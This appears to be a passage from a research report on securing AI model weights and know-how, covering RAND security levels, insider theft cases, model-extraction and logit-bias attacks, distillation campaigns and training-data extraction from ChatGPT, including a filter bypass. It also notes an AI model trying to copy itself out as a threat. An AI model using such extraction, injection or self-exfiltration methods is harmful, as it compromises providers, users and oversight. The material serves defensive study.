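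At SL1, the engineer can log in with a valid password and copy the file. The access log may identify the engineer, but only after the copy has been taken. SL2 makes the theft harder because staff can't keep weights on their laptops and the firm monitors copies across its network. It also requires stronger login methods, such as a hardware key, but the engineer already has one. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

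SL3 is the first level designed to stop this attack. The engineer can reach the weights only through software built to make copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need another person's approval. In an attack tree, the single bribe becomes an AND node, so the competitor must bribe two people. At Schneier's illustrative price of $20,000 each, that costs only $40,000 for an asset worth many millions. The approval rule probably helps more by increasing the risk of exposure, since anyone the competitor approaches may report the offer.

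Limiting access to the weights also leaves fewer people to bribe. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better interfaces would make the choice easier by letting researchers use the weights without being able to copy them.

Two bribed employees might defeat the approval rule. At SL4 they would still face a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, a delay during which others review sensitive actions, and a ban on devices near the machines. The firm also occasionally tests its employees' integrity. At SL5, nobody has unsupervised access, and the rules on moving data should prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts out of the room. A competitor would probably try someone else, such as a person who maintains the hardware or approves the software.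 The higher levels therefore also require much stricter control of suppliers.

### How long a copy takes

The hardware limit works because weights are so large. The time needed to copy them over a network is

time = file size in bits ÷ outgoing bandwidth in bits per second

If a model has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could shrink it to half a terabyte by rounding each weight to half a byte before sending it, though the model would lose some quality. The table assumes that the thief can use the whole connection and that nothing interrupts the transfer.

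| Outgoing bandwidth | Full file (2 TB) | Rounded file (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

At ordinary data-centre speeds, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone answered an alarm. Limiting transfers to one megabit per second would give the firm weeks or months to notice. For even a copy with rounded weights to take a year, the limit would have to be about 0.13 megabits per second.

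The model's answers have to leave by the same route as stolen weights, which makes the theft harder to prevent. If a token takes four bytes, a service that produces a million tokens per second needs 32 megabits per second for its answers. A thief who used all of that capacity could send out the full weights file in about six days, while one who hid the stolen data in a tenth of the traffic would need 58 days.

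RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would disrupt that work badly. The arithmetic suggests that their value depends on how the model is used. A research group that needs only short results can accept a very low limit, but a popular public service needs a much higher one, which lets a thief take far more.

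A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so the firm also has to control what people carry in and out.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's top level into a draft specification in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the first draft, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting. The draft adds requirements to ten families of controls in NIST's general security catalogue.

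The draft assumes an attack operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. As a defence, it proposes a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature.

Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave, which is meant to make theft too slow even if every alarm fails. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning text and combining results inside the enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

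Each enclave must occupy a single site and can't connect directly to another, so training one model across several data centres may become impossible, which could be a serious handicap for the laboratory. One speculative solution in the draft is for staff to carry updates between sites on physical media once a day.

The draft would also place stricter limits on a bribed engineer. It sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, and only those at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a top-level custodian. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private firm can vet its employees well enough without government help.

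The draft has a wider scope than RAND's 2024 report, which dealt only with theft. It also covers preventing attackers from altering models or shutting them down, and its threat model includes an AI model that tries to copy itself out. Such a model would be another kind of insider, but the draft does not yet include measures specific to it.

Some of the necessary hardware does not exist. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell processors rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial chips do not design them to resist physical tampering. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers a narrower task, running models without training them. It proposes centres with one-way data links and says that firms could build them today with proven technology. The centres would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them mainly for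 national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The proposal does not establish whether a laboratory could reach SL5 while doing its normal research.

### Why know-how is harder to isolate

A competitor may not need the weights if it can learn how to train a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper.

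Know-how about training methods can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a two-year lead in methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. A thief would gain less than this, because researchers published many of the improvements.

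The knowledge may also be spread across source code, documents, chat messages, experimental results and the memories of the people who did the work. The bandwidth limit that protects weights gives it almost no protection. At 0.1 megabits per second, the full two-terabyte file would take five years to copy, but a 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method would take eight seconds. Someone who understands the method could also explain it in conversation.

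Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Participants in the study rated attacks through people and through weaknesses in a firm's procedures as highly feasible for every level of attacker, including amateurs. Some of these leaks can happen without a thief, when an employee says too much in a conference talk or to friends.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. The five insight security levels (ISLs) apply this principle increasingly strictly. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, a divided network and measures against insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a laboratory at ISL4 or ISL5 might need isolated buildings, restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and possibly a government's help.

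These restrictions interfere with research more than the protection of weights does. A team can use a model through a restricted interface without handling the file, but researchers can't easily build on an idea they aren't allowed to know about. A firm might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods. It still has to protect the weights, however, because a thief can use them to work out some of the methods.

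### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to prosecutors, he began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. During that time, a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models.

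The original indictment alleged that Ding copied material into Apple Notes and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection, as ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported in March 2024. A Google investigator confronted him in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

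In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, but the trade-secret convictions stand. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria ruled the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period.

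On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

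The published lists of what Linwei Ding took do not include weights. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes files about Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of processors. These files contain know-how in a broad sense, although much of it concerns hardware rather than training methods.

A bandwidth limit would not have stopped this theft, because the more than 2,000 pages covered by the prosecutors' trial evidence would fill only a tiny fraction of a disk. Classifying documents and monitoring insiders, both of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce at ISL3, might have worked better. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's badge to make Ding appear to be in the office while he was in China. The entry controls in the SL5 draft, which include double sets of doors and more than one proof of identity, are meant to prevent such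 sharing of credentials. That much construction seems excessive for this purpose, since comparing badge records with travel or login records might have been enough to detect the borrowed badge.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The second case is still an allegation. US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026 and charged him with using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* sets out the complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe someone had put it there about two days earlier.

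Prosecutors say that security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it. They allege that he went in on 5 October and looked behind the television, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The complaint also describes searches for executives' locations and meeting rooms, and questions about hidden recording equipment sent to a chatbot from an account in his spouse's name. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

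According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, a court filing also described regular contact between Alfozan and a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government directed the recording or received anything from it.

The charge concerns spoken conversations, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Alfozan took weights. If the allegations are true, he sought information that network controls can't protect. The SL5 draft would ban microphones and wireless devices from rooms with access to sensitive models and require soundproofing there. An executive conference room might well fall outside these rules, even though the people in it discuss research, products and business with governments.

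OpenAI reportedly detected the theft sooner than Google did in Ding's case. Its staff apparently found the recorder within days, but the public accounts do not explain how, so it is hard to tell whether they found it through good monitoring or luck.

### What laboratories claim about their security

OpenAI described its security measures to Reuters but did not claim to have reached a particular RAND level. It said its security programme protects against insiders, criminals and states, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Former and current staff have complained that speed took priority over security. They were particularly worried about a shared code repository where anyone with access could see details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one contains no model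 weights.

The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers, without an invitation from OpenAI, used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there, it said, they reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

Their success suggests that an outsider could reach a large amount of know-how without bribing anyone. It also suggests that a repository's size and complexity may no longer protect it, because AI agents can now search it. The break-in neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's statement that the weights were elsewhere.

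In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic user account records. The two accounts give considerably different impressions of how serious the breach was. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

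Security staff from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy. The draft notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it, and their involvement is not evidence that either company meets the future standard. The tests in RAND's levels would provide better evidence. At SL3, a well-funded outside team with access to the firm's designs and code attacks the firm and tries out insider attacks. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools.

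## Copying a model through its public interface

Model extraction means reconstructing a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. An intruder who wants the weights has to get past the company's defences, but a paying customer can attempt extraction through the ordinary service. Researchers have calculated the exact parameters of small models, but have recovered only a small part of the parameters of large language models. Competitors who want to copy a large language model train their own models on its answers instead.

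### Solving for a small model's parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the kinds of model that cloud companies then offered for simple predictions. One of the most popular, logistic regression, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A lender might use one to estimate from a person's income and age whether they will repay a loan. With two features *x₁* and *x₂*, the probability *p* satisfies

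ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *β*

The customer chose the features and can read *p* in the answer, so the only unknowns are the weights *w₁* and *w₂* and the constant *β*. If the API accepts any numbers, the input (0, 0) gives *β*. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give the two weights by subtraction.

Copying a model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. The models in the experiment needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Google charged at least 50 cents per thousand queries, so the attack would have cost less than ten cents.

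Neural networks are harder to copy because the equations have no direct solution. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted a copy until its probabilities matched the ones they had collected from the original. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. They also copied a model that recognised handwritten digits, using 650 queries to Amazon's live service over 70 seconds. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

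The obvious defence is to return only the predicted label, without the probability. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that matched the originals on over 99% of inputs, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as they did with probabilities.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

These methods don't work on a modern language model, because it takes text as input and has billions of weights in a much more complicated design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried to recover only the last layer, and succeeded with models OpenAI was selling at the time.

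To choose each token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, *W*, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, which is higher for more probable tokens. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. GPT-4, for example, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden vectors of the open LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

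In a toy example, a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0), which the attacker can't see.

| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Score for prompt 1 | Score for prompt 2 | Score for prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| runs | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

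In every row, the third score equals twice the second minus the first. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns, because each prompt's scores are computed from only two hidden numbers. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns that can be combined to produce all the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the width of the hidden vector.

To find the width of a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until new answers stop adding to the rank. Rounding errors mean that no column is an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the table. The contributions drop sharply after the last real direction. For five of the six open models tested, the method's estimate was within one of the true width. For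 the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 rather than the 768 in its design, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757.

The collected scores also reveal the matrix, though not in its original form. In the example, the first two columns of scores can substitute for *W*. The hidden vector for prompt 3 then becomes (−1, 2) instead of (5, 0), and the scores stay the same. An attacker who sees only scores can't tell which version the company uses. In general, the attacker learns *W* × *G*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix as wide as the hidden vector.

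No company known to the researchers gave customers the raw scores. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The researchers added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside *R*, the token that was already likeliest. For each of the four, with *z* for the original scores and *y* for the logarithms in the answer,

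*zᵢ* − *z_R* = *yᵢ* − *y_R* − *B*

The attacker knows every term on the right-hand side. If the bias is 10 and the two logarithms are −0.01 and −6.01, the token's original score was 4 below that of *R*. The attacker can repeat this for other tokens to build a full column of scores.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
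| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the layer only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. The attack was cheap but needed many queries. The researchers put the number at under 20 million for ada's layer, so a limit on queries might hinder an attacker more than the price would.

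Nobody can run a model with only its last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of stealing it, though the width gives a clue to the model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret. They knew of no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, whose calculations are not simple multiplications. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows how the scores can reveal a narrow bottleneck one layer deeper, a contribution it describes as modest.

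OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Most of the possible changes take something away from customers. Removing logit bias, for example, would affect customers who use it to keep a model's output in a fixed format. A milder change is to let customers set a bias or see probabilities, but not both in the same query. This would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the scores can also stop the attack, but it may make the model less useful. A company could instead add dummy dimensions to the last layer, which hide the model's true width and barely affect its answers. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide.

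### Copying behaviour by distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to behave like the teacher in some respects, but it has its own weights and may have a different design. Bandwidth limits that slow the theft of a weights file do little to prevent distillation, because the student is trained on the same outputs that the company sells to its customers.

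A developer who wants a student to write better code might send the teacher thousands of programming tasks and train the student on the answers that pass tests. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts so that training favours the better ones. The most useful material is often the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes this reasoning as especially valuable because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

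AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells tools for doing so. The practice is controversial when customers distil a competitor's model without permission, which US companies and officials call a "distillation attack".

### What the companies and agencies reported

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy Google's Gemini models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's own language. Google normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. The breadth of the questions suggested that someone wanted a model that could reason in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.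 It reported seeing no direct attacks on leading models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee the same day, accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In passages quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and disguised their access by using third-party services.

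Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it said that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
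| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. The number of exchanges may be a poor guide to their value, because a few well-chosen ones could improve a laboratory's training. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material even when the original reasoning stays hidden. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

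Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that, so an analyst who looks at one account at a time may find nothing wrong.

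On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's list. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they say the six had taken billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers, and software that switches routes when a provider blocks one. They also say that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product.

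OpenAI made a further accusation on 30 September. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI had disrupted an attempt by more than 15,000 users, starting in July, to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core group of those users to Moonshot.

### What copying costs

Anthropic did not publish the length of the 16 million exchanges, so any price for them is only an illustration. Suppose that in each exchange the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 2,000, at assumed list prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written:

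- reading: 16 million × 1,000 tokens × $3 per million = $48,000
- writing: 16 million × 2,000 tokens × $15 per million = $480,000
- total: $528,000

The total cost depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. A programming agent may read whole files before it writes anything, and at 20,000 tokens read per exchange the total rises to $1.44 million. That is still less than 2% of the $78 million that RAND quotes for training GPT-4. Even someone who thinks stealing a model's weights is irrational might find copying the model attractive at this price.

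Queries are only part of the cost of building a rival model. The copier also needs a student model that can already read and write well, computing power to train it further, and staff to design the prompts and discard poor answers. The copier may also have to pay to set up fraudulent accounts and replace those the provider closes. However, the queries themselves may cost less than the list price. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that transfer stations sell access for a fraction of the official price.

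Copying therefore saves the most for a company that already has a good model and wants to improve particular skills. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, says that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly wrote in an April memo that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026), though he warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem as capable as American ones for a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

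The cost of copying also figures in a dispute over DeepSeek's V3 model, which supposedly cost only $5.6 million to train. The agencies call this figure misleading because it omits the "true cost" of data obtained by distillation. If that means the price of the queries, the omission is probably small. On the assumptions above, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost about $5,000, and ten billion tokens of output from any provider would cost $150,000. The objection makes more sense if the true cost includes what American companies spent to build models that could give those answers. The agencies did not publish their own estimate.

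### Defences and what they cost honest customers

**Detecting accounts and traffic.** Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on the same request arriving through hundreds of coordinated accounts, because a single request, such as one for help with data analysis, looks innocent. The agencies advise companies to watch for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) covers both these signs and stronger identity checks. Some honest customers, such as a company that runs an automated service overnight, would show the same signs.

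Even an accurate detector of model copying can flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has five million accounts, 24,000 of which are used to copy its model. A detector that catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 21,600 copying accounts and 24,880 honest ones. Over half of the flagged accounts would be honest, so the provider would need more evidence before closing them.

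**Sharing intelligence.** Copiers spread their queries across several providers and cloud platforms, so no one company can see the whole campaign. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners who had seen the same behaviour helped it identify the laboratories. The agencies want companies to share internet addresses, query volumes, timing patterns and similar clues much more widely. SecureWorld points out that the companies are competitors, and the agencies did not say who would organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have. Customers may also object if their provider passes details of their activity to its rivals.

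**Hiding the reasoning.** OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. The attackers succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and real copiers may try methods it did not include. Copiers can also still collect the final answers. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from reading it in full to find out where a wrong answer came from.

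The agencies suggest that providers quietly give suspected copiers less useful responses. The model might reason less deeply, reach the correct answer by a different route, or vary its style to make it harder for a student model to learn from it. A provider can also switch the account to a weaker model without telling the customer. Google says some of its defences reduce the performance of student models.

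Secrecy is part of the defence, because a copier who knew about the change could open another account. But an honest customer whom the provider has wrongly flagged doesn't know about it either, so they have no reason to complain and may conclude that the model is poor. SecureWorld observes that since the agencies published this advice, any heavy user might wonder whether their answers are worse than they should be. The agencies do want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because they might otherwise publish results for a model that ordinary customers don't get. Random noise raises a similar problem, since more noise protects the model better but makes its answers less accurate.

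The agencies say that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures. A provider that degrades its answers therefore has to make them bad enough to spoil the training but not so bad that the copier notices.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested its newer methods had reduced the data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. A campaign that would previously have collected 16 million exchanges would still get 1.6 million after a 90% reduction, or 160,000 after a 99% reduction. Even the smaller number is about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic's figure also probably leaves out copying that it did not detect.

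The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic's restrictions led DeepSeek and Moonshot to use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead because they found it less well protected, according to International Business Times UK. If so, the restrictions protected Anthropic but did not stop the laboratories from getting their training data.

A copier can buy other people's conversations with a model instead of querying it directly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, identifies this as a route that remains difficult to stop. A reseller that passes queries to Claude, for example, could record each question and answer and sell the collection later. The traffic would look ordinary because it would come from ordinary customers, and by the time of the sale the provider would have no query left to block. The buyer can't choose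 the questions, so the material is probably less useful than answers to carefully designed prompts. A provider can try to close down unauthorised resellers, but it has much less control over what legitimate customers do with their own records.

### Disputes over the accusations

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised the matter in July, according to The Straits Times. A US official said the Chinese officials were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft but had made no firm commitments. Moonshot has denied that it developed its models through distillation. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

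Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions and described its methods, such as matching technical details of requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the records, which would contain customer data and could show copiers how to avoid detection. The agencies named the models that each company had allegedly copied, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in their advisory for the claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. There is even less public evidence for the reported copying of GPT-6 Astra, since nobody has released account records or training data.

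The Reuters investigation is useful because it does not depend on claims by American AI companies. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. They found Chinese researchers using American models to produce answers and code, and companies building software to automate the work. These documents are good evidence that the practice is common in China, but they do not show that any particular laboratory used fraudulent accounts.

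It is also unclear whether unauthorised distillation is theft. Google calls it both intellectual-property theft and a violation of its terms of service, but only the second claim can be checked simply by reading a contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the laboratories of breaking "corporate law", whereas Anthropic's own post refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation is not theft.

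Trade-secrets law is harder to apply to copying through a public interface than to the case of Linwei Ding, who copied files that Google kept confidential. A company that sells a model's answers to the public can't easily claim that those answers are secret, even if the customer gave a false name to get them. It may have a stronger case over the model's hidden reasoning, which it took steps to withhold.

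American companies have also trained models on one another's outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Authors and publishers have sued both OpenAI and Anthropic for training on their work without permission. This weakens the AI companies' complaint that learning from someone else's work without permission is wrong in itself, though it doesn't give a competitor the right to use fraudulent accounts. The companies also argue that copying is unsafe because a student model can learn dangerous skills from a teacher model without learning to refuse dangerous requests. That concern applies whoever does the copying and whatever the contract says.

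How much the copied outputs improved the rival models is the hardest question to answer. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development and cite its scale and sophistication, but the amount of data a company collected does not show how much its model learned from it. Even in MiniMax's case, which Anthropic watched from data collection to the model's launch, Anthropic could not see how the model would have performed without Claude's answers.

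Some of the details published by the agencies also raise doubts. The agencies list the American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, and they say that R1 came out in early 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, so its answers could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which can be used without a fraudulent account because OpenAI publishes its weights for anyone to download and run.

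A proper way to test how much the American models' answers helped would be to train two copies of the same student model, one with those answers and one without, and compare them. Only the Chinese laboratories have the data and the original student models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

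## Training data recovered from a model's answers

A language model's answers may repeat parts of its training data word for word. A model has memorised a training example if someone can recover that example from it. Memorisation matters most when the training data contains private or copyrighted text, because a customer may be able to obtain that text without breaking into the database that holds the original. An assistant that reveals a document it has permission to open is a separate problem, since that document may never have been in the training data.

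### The ChatGPT extraction of 2023

An outsider trying to recover training text must get the model to produce it and then confirm that it came from the training data, because fluent output may be either copied or new. An earlier team confirmed only about 600 examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by searching the web for each one by hand.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check for memorised output. They combined four public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte corpus and built an index to search it quickly. They counted output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the corpus exactly. To choose that threshold, they looked for overlaps between one of the collections and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was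 longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to be safe.

The check misses training text that isn't in the corpus. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 of them, but the corpus contained only 70.

The researchers found that a certain kind of repetitive request made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and produce text like that of ordinary web pages. Most of this text was nonsense, but some of it was training data. ChatGPT had seemed safe at first because only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages in the corpus, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that was not a chatbot. With the repetitive requests, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as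 phone numbers and email addresses.

Nasr and colleagues thought an attacker with more money might recover hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This estimate assumes that ChatGPT would behave like a much smaller open model if queried further. A standard statistical method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million sequences, which the researchers considered far too low.

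The study also exposed a weakness in the usual test for memorisation, which gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues correctly. The researchers ran this test on ChatGPT with 1,000 of the longest passages they had recovered from it. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related model completed 75%. Chat training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it. A company that tests only its finished chatbot could therefore wrongly conclude that the model has memorised very little.

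The researchers discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that by November OpenAI had begun to block such prompts, and ChatGPT flagged them as violations of its terms. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe how they and their Dropbox colleagues got past the filter with a variation on the attack and recovered training text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI had widened the filter by 29 January.

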